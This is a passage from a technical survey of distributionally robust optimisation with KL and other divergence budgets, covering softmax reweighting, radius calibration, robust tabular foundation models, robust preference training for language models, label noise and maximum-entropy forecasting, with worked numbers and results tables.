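The proof rests on the fact that an unbiased prior has an error rate of 1 − 1/K under every test distribution. A change of inputs therefore can't affect π, and can affect ρ only to the extent that ρ differs from π. The conclusion is correct, but it also makes the bound useless for a model that has learned anything. The training error of π is 1 − 1/K too, and that of ρ can be lower by at most half of ‖ρ − π‖₁. Hence

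average training error of ρ + 2‖ρ − π‖₁ ≥ 1 − 1/K + 1.5‖ρ − π‖₁.

The bound is never below the error rate of random guessing, and it is lowest without fine-tuning. With two labels, a training error of 5% requires a distance of at least 0.9, so the bound is at least 1.85 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. A more careful proof replaces the factor 2 with 1, which lowers the 1.85 to 0.95, but the bound is still never below chance.

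Loukas and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can supply the prior. But a useful pretrained model may already do much better than chance, and then it isn't unbiased. The proof then leaves an additional term, the largest change in the prior's error rate between the training data and a permitted test distribution. By the same calculation, the bound with this term never falls below the prior's worst-case risk. The argument can therefore put an upper bound on the harm from fine-tuning, but it cannot show that fine-tuning makes a model more robust.

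The argument for small changes to a model's initial parameters has to depend on experiments. With ordinary training on ColoredMNIST, choosing the model closest to its initial parameters raised accuracy on reversed colours only from 10.2% to 11.0%, and lowered accuracy in one of the easier groups from 71.1% to 66.9%. *Revisiting Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, and testing it on shifted data. One benchmark, DomainNet, tests a model trained on one style of picture, such as sketches, on three others.

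| Method | DomainNet, accuracy (%) | Four shifted ImageNet sets, accuracy (%) | iWildCam, macro F1 on new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 70.1 | 59.1 | 12.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 56.5 | 36.4 |
| LoRA | 69.0 | 59.9 | 35.9 |
| Mixout | 67.3 | 54.4 | 32.9 |
| GMixout | 72.3 | 60.7 | 37.0 |

LoRA trains only a small set of added parameters. Mixout repeatedly resets randomly chosen parameters to their pretrained values during training, and GMixout resets them to a moving average instead. On DomainNet, where the pretrained model was good, all three restricted methods beat full fine-tuning. On iWildCam, where it was poor, LoRA and Mixout did worse than full fine-tuning. Mixout, which pulls parameters most directly towards their original values, also did worse than full fine-tuning on the ImageNet sets. GMixout, whose reference point moves during training, was the best of the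 five methods in every column.

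## Budgets over samples, groups and data generators

Robust training recomputes its weights from the model's current losses, whereas weights based on input density do not depend on how well the model is doing. If the distribution is over a finite list of items, robust training requires no density estimate. The items can be training examples, groups of examples or programs that generate data. The mathematics is the same in each case, but the guarantee covers only mixtures of the listed items.

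### Softmax weights and the training loop

Let w be a set of non-negative weights on n items that sum to 1, and give every item the reference weight 1/n. As with the uniform density, a KL budget of γ around equal weights is an entropy floor:

H(w) ≥ log n − γ.

The number e^(H(w)) is an effective number of items, and the entropy floor keeps it at or above n e^(−γ). With 1,000 items and a budget of 0.5 nats, it is at least about 607. Keeping e^(H(w)) large is a weaker requirement than keeping the effective sample size large. If one example out of 10,000 has a tenth of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, e^(H(w)) is about 5,500 but the effective sample size is about 99. A budget of 0.6 nats permits these weights.

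The worst weights are the exponential tilt of equal weights, known in machine learning as a softmax:

w_i = exp(ηℓ_i) / Σ exp(ηℓ_j).

The training loop is then:

1. Compute the loss of every item under the current model.
2. Find the η at which H(w) = log n − γ. Entropy falls steadily as η rises, so bisection works.
3. Compute the weights.
4. Update the model to reduce Σ w_i ℓ_i, holding the weights fixed, and return to step 1.

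For example, suppose five items have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5, and the budget is 0.2 nats. The divergence is 0.154 at η = 1, 0.343 at 1.5, 0.241 at 1.25 and 0.195 at 1.125. The search converges to η = 1.138, where the weights are 0.094, 0.105, 0.132, 0.208 and 0.461. These weights raise the average loss from 0.6 to 0.94.

Holding the weights fixed in step 4 gives the correct gradient of the worst-case risk. The weights maximise the average loss within the budget, so a small change in them has no first-order effect. This no longer holds if someone fixes η by hand and differentiates through the softmax, which multiplies each item's weight in the gradient by 1 + η(ℓ_i − L), where L is the weighted average loss. This factor puts even more emphasis on high losses and can make a low-loss item's weight negative.

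The largest useful budget is log n for n equally weighted samples, or the logarithm of one over the smallest weight if the reference weights are unequal. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* tests budgets from 0 to 25% of this maximum. One of its test problems is choosing how much stock to order after seeing 100 past demands. On new demands, the robust orders cost slightly more on average, but their costs varied less.

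A budget set as a fraction of the maximum KL divergence is easy to specify but hard to interpret. If the rarest demand in a sample of 100 occurred five times, the maximum is log 20 = 3.0 nats. If another value had occurred once, the maximum would be log 100 = 4.6 nats, and every budget set this way would rise by about half. With equal weights, 10% of the maximum is 0.46 nats for 100 items and 1.38 nats for a million, so the same percentage permits a larger shift when there are more data.

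### When the items are training examples

A KL ball around a training sample contains only reweightings of that sample. It can therefore represent a change in how common the observed examples are, or the error from a limited sample, but not new kinds of input.

A model that fits every training example also makes the worst case uninformative. If every training loss is below 0.01, so is the worst-case loss at any budget, no matter how badly the model does on new inputs. As the losses shrink, the weights become nearly equal if η is fixed. If the budget is fixed instead, η grows and tiny differences in loss determine the weights.

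### Calibrating the radius from data

If sampling error is the only concern, statistics can supply the radius. The earlier approximation for small budgets puts the worst-case mean loss at about μ + √(2γV), where μ and V are now the sample mean and variance of the loss. The usual upper 95% confidence limit for the population mean is μ + 1.645√(V/n). The two agree when

γ = 1.645² / (2n) ≈ 1.35/n.

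For 10,000 examples, the budget needed to account for sampling error is 0.000135 nats. A budget of 0.1 nats on the same sample raises the mean loss by about 45 standard errors. Budgets large enough to describe a real change of population are therefore far larger than those needed for sampling error.

John Duchi, Peter Glynn and Hongseok Namkoong justify this calibration in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* for a broad family of divergences, including KL in either order. The order matters little at this scale because both versions have the same quadratic approximation near zero. In a later paper than the one on small budgets, Lam uses D(P_n‖q), where P_n is the sample and q is a reweighting of it. He also enlarges the radius when the guarantee has to hold for many possible decisions at once, which is necessary if someone chooses the model after seeing the data.

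Lam points out that such a ball may be unable to contain the true distribution. If inputs are continuous, the population is not a reweighting of the sample, so no radius is large enough. The guarantee still holds because it concerns only the average loss, which obeys the central limit theorem. Containing the whole distribution would take a much larger radius even with finitely many outcomes. For 1,000 outcomes and a very large sample size n, the radius must be about 540/n with the sample as the first argument of the KL divergence, roughly 400 times the radius needed for one mean.

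Bart Van Parys, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn proved the optimality result for the reversed KL ball with a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows. They also use D(P_n‖q), with the sample first, but q can be any distribution on the known set of possible outcomes, including outcomes not in the sample. The probability that the true expected loss exceeds the worst case then falls roughly as e^(−nγ). A failure probability of 5% corresponds to γ = log(20)/n, or about 3.0/n. The Chernoff bound used earlier for a classifier's uniform risk is the same calculation for zero-one loss.

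This fixed-radius guarantee does not carry over to softmax weights, which come from D(w‖P_n), with the sample as the second argument. If a classifier makes no errors on 100 examples, reweighting them gives a worst-case error of 0 at every budget. A ball of radius 0.03 nats with the sample as the first argument gives 3%, which is also the standard 95% upper limit on an error rate after 100 trials without a failure.

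### Groups

With a budget over groups, the worst-case distribution can change only the proportions of the groups. Suppose three groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the population, with error rates of 4%, 10% and 30%. The overall error rate is 6.2%. With a budget of 0.1 nats over the groups, the worst mix raises the third group's share to 16.8% and the overall error rate to 9.4%. The same budget over individual inputs allows an error rate of 19.5%, because weight can also shift towards the misclassified inputs within each group.

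The smaller number is appropriate only if the groups capture the shifts that matter, but a random sample from each group is enough to estimate it. It also applies to unseen inputs, as long as each group's new members resemble its old ones.

### Reweighting data generators

A program that generates data can produce new examples indefinitely, so a model cannot lower its loss by memorising a fixed set. This makes it attractive to place a robust budget over generators. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2025) applies this idea to tabular foundation models, which take a table with some labelled rows and predict the missing labels without further training. The paper starts from TabPFN V2, which learned to do this from synthetic tables.

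Each synthetic table comes from a small random neural network that turns noise into features and labels. Settings control properties such as the network's size, the number of features, the share of categorical features and the amount of missing data. The worst case is over distributions Q on these settings. The 2025 version has no reference distribution and imposes an entropy floor on Q.

In *RAD-TFM*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026) replaced the entropy floor with a KL budget around a reference distribution P. They prove in the appendix that the worst-case distribution Q is proportional to P times a softmax factor, and that when P is uniform, a budget of ρ is equivalent to the entropy floor H(Q) ≥ log n − ρ.

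### Why the loss is measured against a baseline

Maximising raw loss over generators would favour those with random labels. Suppose one generator labels rows by tossing a fair coin, and the model already achieves the lowest possible average log loss, 0.693. On a second generator, the model's loss is 0.30, but a good conventional method achieves 0.10. The raw loss is higher on the first generator, although training on it teaches the model nothing. Peroni and colleagues call the difference between the model's loss and the best achievable loss the optimality gap. It is 0 for the first generator and at least 0.20 for the second.

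The best achievable loss is the conditional entropy of the label given the features, which is usually unknown. Peroni and colleagues replace it with the lowest loss among conventional methods such as random forests and boosted trees. No method can beat the conditional entropy in expectation, so this substitution should, if anything, underestimate the gap. But the algorithm takes the lowest baseline loss separately on each generated table. With several baselines and a limited number of test rows, that loss is low partly by chance, so the estimated gap can be too large.

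### How the adversary and the model alternate

In each round, a search procedure proposes 100 settings and estimates the gap for each from 20 generated tables. Bisection finds the η that uses up the budget, and the model then trains on new tables from settings drawn with the softmax probabilities. After five rounds, the baselines also include the original model, so a gap appears on any generator where the model has become worse. No run used more than 90,000 training tables.

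The 2026 experiments set ρ to a tenth of the largest possible divergence. For 100 equally weighted settings, that would be 0.46 nats, which leaves an effective number of 63. However, the search looks for settings with large gaps, so even equal weights on its proposals are far from uniform over all settings. If the full grid had a million settings, an equal mixture of 100 would be 9.2 nats below the maximum entropy. The floor in the 2025 algorithm also applies only to the proposals, so it permits much more concentration than the formula for the full grid implies.

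The reference P in the 2026 version comes from real data. The researchers summarise each real table with 64 numbers that describe its format, the geometry of its features and how predictable its labels are. They then use a version of the Wasserstein distance to look for a mixture of generators whose tables have a similar distribution of summaries. The real tables are the training portions of the benchmark datasets on which they later test the model. This is a legitimate use of known data, but it means the full method partly adapts to a known domain as well as protecting against an unknown one.

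### Results and ablation

The main measure is AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The table gives the mean AUC for TabPFN V2 with no further training, with the domain-adapted reference alone, with the adversary alone and with both.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Base model | Domain adaptation only | Robustness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
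| PMLB | 91 | 0.9088 | 0.9121 | 0.9109 | 0.9119 |
| TabPertNet | 70 | 0.8019 | 0.8093 | 0.8113 | 0.8185 |
| TabArena | 21 | 0.8725 | 0.8738 | 0.8743 | 0.8765 |
| Genomics | 11 | 0.9675 | 0.9699 | 0.9679 | 0.9713 |
| Healthcare | 31 | 0.8915 | 0.8937 | 0.8938 | 0.8951 |
| Engineering | 20 | 0.9402 | 0.9403 | 0.9386 | 0.9422 |
| All datasets | 244 | 0.8780 | 0.8819 | 0.8818 | 0.8851 |

The gains are consistent but small. The full method improved pooled AUC by 0.0071, and each component alone improved it by about half as much. The adversary alone made the model slightly worse on the engineering datasets. About two thirds of the full method's pooled gain comes from TabPertNet. A fifth of that portion comes from one dataset on employee satisfaction, where AUC rose from 0.433, which is worse than guessing, to 0.655.

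The abstract reports a larger number, an improvement of up to 10.8 percentage points over the strongest baseline. This number is based on normalised AUC, which gives the worst model on each dataset 0 and the best 1, so a dataset on which all models are within 0.01 of each other counts as much as one on which they differ by 0.3.

Peroni and colleagues describe the robustness-only runs as using only robust parameter selection. This suggests a uniform reference, which would make the runs a test of an entropy floor, but the paper does not specify the reference. The 2025 experiments provide more direct evidence because they certainly used a floor. In those experiments, mean normalised AUC rose from 0.748 to 0.817 on 74 TabPertNet datasets and from 0.903 to 0.930 on 21 TabArena datasets.

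The ablation lacks a run that draws generators uniformly without an adversary, so some or all of the gain from robustness alone could be due to extra training on varied synthetic tables. The increase from 0.8819 to 0.8851 after adding the adversary to domain adaptation is better evidence for the adversary, since both of those models had extra training on suitable tables.

Fine-tuning on real tables did much worse than the full method over long runs. On TabArena, fine-tuning lowered AUC by 0.0844 after 30,000 training tables, while the full method raised it by 0.0040. This comparison somewhat favours the full method, because its figure comes from a selected checkpoint and the fine-tuning figure comes from the last one. After 500 tables, fine-tuning was ahead, with a gain of 0.0011 against 0.0005.

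The method also helped TabICL V2, a model with a different architecture. Its mean normalised AUC rose from 0.837 to 0.868 with the full method and to 0.850 with fine-tuning, though the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

### The foreign-exchange failure

The method failed on 64 datasets of daily exchange rates, where mean AUC was 0.6602 before training and 0.6597 after. Each day in these datasets depends on the days before, but the generators produced rows with no order in time, and no mixture of them came close to the real tables.

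The researchers then added a generator with settings for persistence over time and for how far ahead the label lies. AUC rose to 0.6652, although the new mixture still covered only about 5% of the real tables by their measure. The original failure again reflects a limitation of KL divergence, since no budget can add a mechanism that none of the generators has.

### Preference training of language models

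Developers often train language models on human preferences. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a KL budget to this kind of training, because the people who use a model may have different preferences from those who supplied the data. Each training example is a prompt with two responses and a label for the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method they start from, has the loss

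ℓ = log(1 + exp(−βh)).

Here h measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with a fixed reference model, and β is a positive constant. At the start of training, h is zero for every example, so every example has the same loss, log 2. If βh becomes 2 on one example and −2 on another, their losses are 0.127 and 2.127.

The robust version gives each example a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), so τ = 1/η. This is an approximation because Xu and colleagues choose τ by hand instead of solving for it from the budget. They attribute the approximation to replacing a constant in the exact formula with the average loss, but that constant cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

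With a fixed τ, the budget changes during training. In the earlier example with five losses, τ = 1 corresponds to 0.154 nats. If training halved every loss, the same τ would correspond to only 0.036 nats. The experiments used very small values of τ. At τ = 0.005, an example with a loss of 0.65 gets 22,000 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.60. The formula as written then puts nearly all the weight on the few worst examples, which is closer to minimising the maximum loss than to guarding against a moderate shift.

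For a simplified class of models, the researchers prove that the error in the robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), a slower guarantee than the n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. It is still an open question whether the slower rate is unavoidable.

### Which shifts the experiments tested

In the first experiment, a small language model learned from artificial preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, with a small weight on anger. The test preferences moved gradually towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences matched the training ones and got worse as they moved apart, while the robust model stayed stable. The shift changes the labels for given responses, so it isn't covariate shift. Reweighting can help because the training labels were random and included some choices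 that favoured anger.

The second experiment used a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities, such as honesty and coherence. The researchers trained on pairs of qualities and tested on five scores, three of them absent from training. The robust model beat DPO on all five, including those it had trained on. Protection against a shift does not explain the improvement on the trained qualities, so the weighting may have helped the optimisation in some other way.

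The third experiment trained Llama models on preferences from the same reward model, then tested their abilities with standard benchmarks. The scores below are for the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

| Test | 3B, DPO | 3B, robust (τ = 0.005) | 8B, DPO | 8B, robust (τ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
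| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The improvements in mathematics and instruction following are large, but the comparison omits the models' scores before preference training. A score of 0.03 in mathematics suggests that DPO may have damaged the 8B model, in which case the robust version might only have done less damage. The 8B model also lost 0.08 on multistep reasoning, mostly on tasks about locating objects and dividing people into teams. The results have no error bars, and testing these abilities does not involve a preference shift whose size could be compared with a budget.

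### Wrong labels and outliers

High-loss weighting treats a wrong label much like a rare, difficult input, because the model has a high loss on both. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong, and a classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on every input. The loss is 0.105 on correctly labelled examples and 2.303 on mislabelled ones. With η = 1, a mislabelled example gets nine times the weight of a correct one, so wrong labels account for 8.3% of the total weight. If the classifier instead gives the true label a probability of 0.99, a mislabelled example gets 99 times the weight, and wrong labels account for 50% of the total.

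A fixed budget limits this effect. With a budget of 0.106 nats, the share stays at 8.3% however confident the classifier becomes. A fixed η has no such limit, so the wrong labels gain influence as the model improves. This is a good reason to solve for η at every step instead of setting it by hand.

Averaging the loss over the possible labels at each input would avoid the problem, but most datasets have only one label per input. Groups can partly substitute for this because averaging over many examples dilutes individual mistakes. For generators, the optimality gap has a similar effect because it subtracts the loss that no model could avoid.

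If the rate ε of wrong labels is known and the same everywhere, a correction is available for two-label problems, including preferences. It replaces the loss on the recorded label by

( (1−ε) · loss on the recorded label − ε · loss on the other label ) / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random mistakes, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. Xu and colleagues mention a preference-training method by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan that likewise assumes a known ε. Combining the correction with a softmax doesn't solve the problem, because the corrected loss can still be too high in individual cases, and an exponential weight magnifies those cases.

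Other remedies limit the influence of extreme losses. One can cap each example's weight, or discard the 1% of examples with the highest losses before computing the weights. A negative η gives less weight to examples with higher losses. All of these also reduce the weight of rare, correctly labelled inputs on which the model does badly, the inputs robust training is meant to protect. The loss alone can't distinguish these inputs from mislabelled ones, so someone has to check a sample of the high-loss examples or get a second label for them.

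## Log loss and the maximum-entropy predictor

When a learner can choose any probability forecast and is scored by log loss, the best robust choice is the highest-entropy distribution in the whole robustness set. Entropy also determines the worst test distribution for a fixed classifier, but there the maximum is taken only over distributions with the same mass on the error set.

The worst-case distribution for a fixed classifier and the maximum-entropy distribution can have the lowest and highest entropy in the same set. When the set contains every distribution with at least a given minimum entropy, the worst case has exactly that minimum, unless the budget is large enough to make the error rate 100%, and the maximum-entropy distribution is uniform.

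### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are n possible outcomes. The learner chooses a forecast p, and an opponent then chooses the true distribution q from a robustness set Q. The learner wants the forecast that achieves

min over p, max over q ∈ Q, of −Σ q_j log p_j.

The theorem requires Q to be compact and convex and to contain a distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability. The unique best forecast is then q*, the highest-entropy member of Q, and its worst-case loss is H(q*). Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, credit the result to Topsøe (1979) and extend it to other losses. Kurihara, Yamakawa and Izunaga (2026), in *A Unifying View of Distributionally Robust Optimization for Probability Smoothing*, give a full three-step proof for finitely many outcomes.

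1. Let the opponent choose first. By Gibbs' inequality, the best reply to q is to forecast q itself, with loss H(q). The opponent therefore chooses the q in Q with the highest entropy. It exists because Q is compact, and it is unique because entropy is strictly concave and Q is convex.
2. Exchange the order by Sion's minimax theorem, as in Theorem C.1 of Loukas and colleagues. The loss here is infinite where p_j = 0, so first require every p_j to be at least some small δ. Replacing p_j by (1−nδ)p_j + δ turns any forecast into a permitted one and raises its loss by at most −log(1−nδ), which is 0.003 nats for three outcomes and δ = 0.001. As δ goes to zero, the restriction stops mattering, and the smallest worst-case loss is H(q*).
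3. Identify the forecast. If p is a best forecast, its loss under q* is at most H(q*). But that loss equals H(q*) + D(q*‖p), so D(q*‖p) = 0 and p = q*.

The forecast q* gives every outcome a positive probability, since otherwise its expected loss would be infinite under the strictly positive member of Q. This best forecast lies in Q even though the learner was free to choose one outside it.

If Q is not convex, its maximum-entropy distribution can fail to minimize the worst-case expected log loss. Suppose Q contains only the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each has entropy 0.325 nats, but forecasting either one gives an expected log loss of 2.08 nats if the other is true. The minimax forecast is (0.5, 0.5), which is not in Q and has an expected log loss of 0.693 nats in both cases.

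A shorter proof works when Q is the set of all distributions with a given mean. The highest-entropy member has an exponential form, so its log loss is a linear function of the outcome, and its average loss is the same under every q in Q. For outcomes 0, 1 and 2 with mean 1.575, the best forecast is the earlier tilt (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). Its average log loss is 0.833 nats under every distribution with that mean.

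### A KL ball around an estimate

Let p̂ be an estimate that gives every outcome a positive probability, and let Q be the KL ball D(q‖p̂) ≤ γ. We need the highest-entropy q in this ball. With a multiplier λ for the budget and ν for the total probability, the derivative condition is

−log q_j − 1 − λ( log(q_j/p̂_j) + 1 ) + ν = 0.

Hence (1+λ) log q_j equals λ log p̂_j plus a constant, and

q*_j = p̂_j^t / Σ p̂_k^t, with t = λ/(1+λ).

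Since λ is never negative, t lies between 0 and 1. A zero budget gives t = 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged. As the budget grows, t falls and the probabilities become flatter. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), a paper on making generative models forget part of their training data, derives the same formula with a temperature T = 1/t.

Exponential tilting gives the same answer. If the forecast is q*, the loss on outcome j is −log q*_j, so the worst-case distribution is proportional to p̂_j · (q*_j)^(−η). Since this distribution is q* itself, q* must be proportional to p̂^(1/(1+η)).

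For p̂ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the solutions are:

| t | Budget γ (nats) | Best forecast | Its worst-case loss | Worst-case loss of p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 0.75 | 0.017 | 0.616, 0.241, 0.143 | 0.920 | 0.937 |
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.523, 0.279, 0.198 | 1.016 | 1.091 |
| 0.25 | 0.179 | 0.426, 0.312, 0.262 | 1.078 | 1.257 |
| 0 | 0.324 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.423 |

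Flattening lowers the worst-case loss by exactly γ for budgets up to 0.324, because the flattened distribution is also the worst case for the forecast p̂. If the estimate p̂ was right, however, flattening increases the loss. At t = 0.5, the flattened forecast has a loss 0.069 nats higher than p̂, and the uniform forecast has a loss 0.297 nats higher. Grünwald and Dawid do not say whether such a trade-off is wise, but they warn that minimax methods have their own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

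The best forecast is uniform at every budget of at least D(u‖p̂) = 0.324 nats. Kurihara and colleagues show that, in general, the uniform forecast is best exactly when Q contains the uniform distribution. A set defined by an entropy floor on the outcomes always contains it, so the best forecast under a floor is uniform at every budget, whatever the data, and a useful forecast requires a set centred on an estimate instead.

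Temperature scaling uses the same exponent t to correct overconfident classifiers and to adjust how random a language model's text is. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe temperature scaling as finding the distribution closest to p̂ in KL divergence among those with a chosen entropy, a result they trace to Sgarro in 1978. They also note that it never changes the order of the probabilities. For any t above 0, a classifier that picks the most likely label therefore makes the same predictions and has the same error rate.

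The formula doesn't hold for text when a program flattens each token's probabilities separately, as language models usually do (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B there is only one. The three sequences have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with entropy 1.089. Flattening each token's probabilities completely changes these to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The entropy falls to 1.040 because B becomes more common and nothing random follows it. Mattei and Loureiro construct a similar two-token example in which a higher temperature lowers the entropy of the text.

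### Outcomes never observed

If an outcome is absent from the sample, its estimated probability is zero, and 0^t is still zero for every positive t. No finite budget can change that, as with any KL ball. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the divergences that behave this way are those whose penalty grows faster than linearly with the density ratio, as s log s does. The ball then contains no strictly positive distribution, so the theorem applies only after we delete the unseen outcomes. The forecast flattens towards uniform over the observed outcomes, and its loss is infinite if an unseen one occurs.

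Statisticians call this the zero-frequency problem. The standard remedy, Laplace smoothing, adds the same small count to every outcome. Izunaga, Kurihara and colleagues (2025), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Distributionally Robust Optimization with q-Norm Ambiguity Sets*, instead limit the size of the vector q − p̂. Changing a zero to a small positive number is then a small change, so the set of allowed distributions contains strictly positive ones, which makes the best forecast strictly positive too.

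In one example, the empirical distribution p̂ is (0, 0.07, 0.465, 0.465), and the absolute changes to it may add up to at most 0.3. The best forecast is (0.11, 0.11, 0.39, 0.39). Entropy rises fastest when probability moves from the most likely outcome to the least likely, so the solution moves 0.15 from the two common outcomes to the two rare ones and makes the rare ones equally likely. The forecast therefore gives the same probability to an outcome with a frequency of 7% and one that never occurred.

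Limiting the Euclidean distance from p̂ preserves such differences until the forecast becomes uniform. For p̂ = (0, 0.15, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40) and a limit of 0.2, the forecast is (0.134, 0.179, 0.179, 0.233, 0.274). Laplace smoothing that gives the unseen outcome the same probability produces nearly the same forecast, (0.134, 0.184, 0.184, 0.233, 0.266).

Both methods give all unseen outcomes the same probability, which is unreasonable if some resemble observed ones. Kurihara and colleagues therefore use optimal transport, which accounts for how far probability mass moves, as the Wasserstein distance does. Distributions within any positive budget can then give unseen outcomes positive probability, as *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes for Wasserstein balls.

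For example, suppose every review of a restaurant so far gives it three stars out of five. If the transport budget is an average of 0.8 stars, the highest-entropy distribution is (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), where the probability halves with each star of distance from three. A norm set that leaves three stars with probability 0.4 would give each of the other ratings 0.15. The transport forecast becomes uniform at a budget of 1.2 stars, the average distance from three stars under the uniform distribution.

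The reversed KL ball also allows unseen outcomes to have positive probability, but *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that its worst-case distribution can have an unrealistic spike at the edge of the range. This objection applies to a fixed loss. The maximum-entropy forecast has no such spike because it gives every unseen outcome the same probability, which is lower than that of any observed outcome.

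### Smoothing experiments

Kurihara and colleagues compared Laplace smoothing, the squared-change set and optimal transport on distributions over 100 categories arranged in a line. In the two structured cases, the true distribution had three bell-shaped peaks. In the two unstructured cases, they drew the probabilities at random, without regard to position. The table gives the KL divergence of the true distribution from the forecast, which is the extra log loss from not knowing the truth, averaged over 50 samples of 100 observations each.

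| True distribution | Laplace | Squared changes | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal peaks | 0.173 | 0.178 | 0.058 |
| Three unequal peaks | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.066 |
| Random, evenly spread | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.309 |
| Random, concentrated | 0.285 | 0.287 | 0.452 |

Optimal transport cut the extra loss by about two thirds when neighbouring categories had similar probabilities, but raised it by 29% and 59% when they did not. So the gain depends on knowing correctly which categories are alike. Samples of 50 gave the same ranking. With 100 observations, optimal transport took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per forecast, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the squared-change set.

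These numbers are optimistic for all three methods because the researchers tuned each on another 10,000 observations from the true distribution. Someone with that much data could estimate the 100 probabilities directly, with an extra loss of roughly 0.005. Choosing the radius would be much harder with only the 100 observations.

### Forecasting a label from an input

In supervised learning, the learner sees an input X before forecasting a label Y, so the relevant quantity is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the entropy of the label at each input averaged over the inputs. Farnia and Tse (2016) prove in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* that, under similar conditions, the best robust forecast at each input is the label probabilities of the distribution in Q with the highest conditional entropy.

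Their main robustness set keeps the observed distribution of inputs and requires certain averages of products of inputs and labels to stay close to their sample values. For log loss, the solution is logistic regression, and looser limits on the averages correspond to stronger regularisation. Covariate shift is the reverse case, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the true label probabilities for each input do not, so an unrestricted learner would have no reason to flatten those probabilities.

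For other losses, Grünwald and Dawid replace Shannon entropy with the smallest expected loss that any prediction can achieve. For squared loss, this is the variance. So in the earlier example where a model had to predict one constant, the best robust constant (0.257) was the mean of the permitted distribution with the highest variance.

Zero-one loss is harder because several predictions can be equally good for the least favourable distribution. Suppose the probability of label 1 may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest achievable error rate is highest when that probability is 0.5, where always predicting 1, always predicting 0 and tossing a coin are all wrong 50% of the time. But only the coin toss keeps the error rate at 50% throughout the set, while either fixed label can be wrong 60% of the time. Farnia and Tse therefore allow random predictions, which also turn an intractable training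 problem into a convex one.

### Losses between zero-one and log loss

Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, study the losses in between. If h is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the loss is

β(1 − h^(1/β)), for β ≥ 1.

At β = 1 this loss is 1 − h, the error rate of a classifier that picks labels at random with its own probabilities. As β grows, it approaches log loss. For β above 1, the worst-case label probabilities are provably proportional to h^((β−1)/β), so they equal the forecast only in the limit of log loss. At β = 1.4, a classifier that gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has worst-case label probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.35. Forecasting the least favourable distribution itself would not be optimal for such a loss.

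Earlier methods used these losses with softmax probabilities, which makes the loss non-convex in the classifier's scores. The minimax version derives the probabilities from the loss and is convex in the scores. Its worst-case risk also bounds the random classifier's error rate if the true distribution lies in Q. But the experiments set the tolerance on the averages far below the level that would ensure that Q contains the true distribution with high probability, so they test the loss more than the error bound.

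The researchers trained image classifiers with some labels replaced at random. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the results with 40% wrong labels were:

| Training loss | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax version | 52.7 | 23.5 |
| Earlier version | 51.4 | 37.2 |
| Log loss | 42.3 | 6.1 |
| Minimax version of 1 − h | 42.0 | 60.5 |

With correct labels, the first three methods were within half a percentage point of each other in accuracy. On two easier datasets with 40% wrong labels, the earlier version was more accurate than the minimax version, by 1.1 points on pictures of clothing and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The minimax version's calibration error, which measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the observed frequencies, was lower by 6.1 points on the clothing pictures and 0.8 on CIFAR-10.
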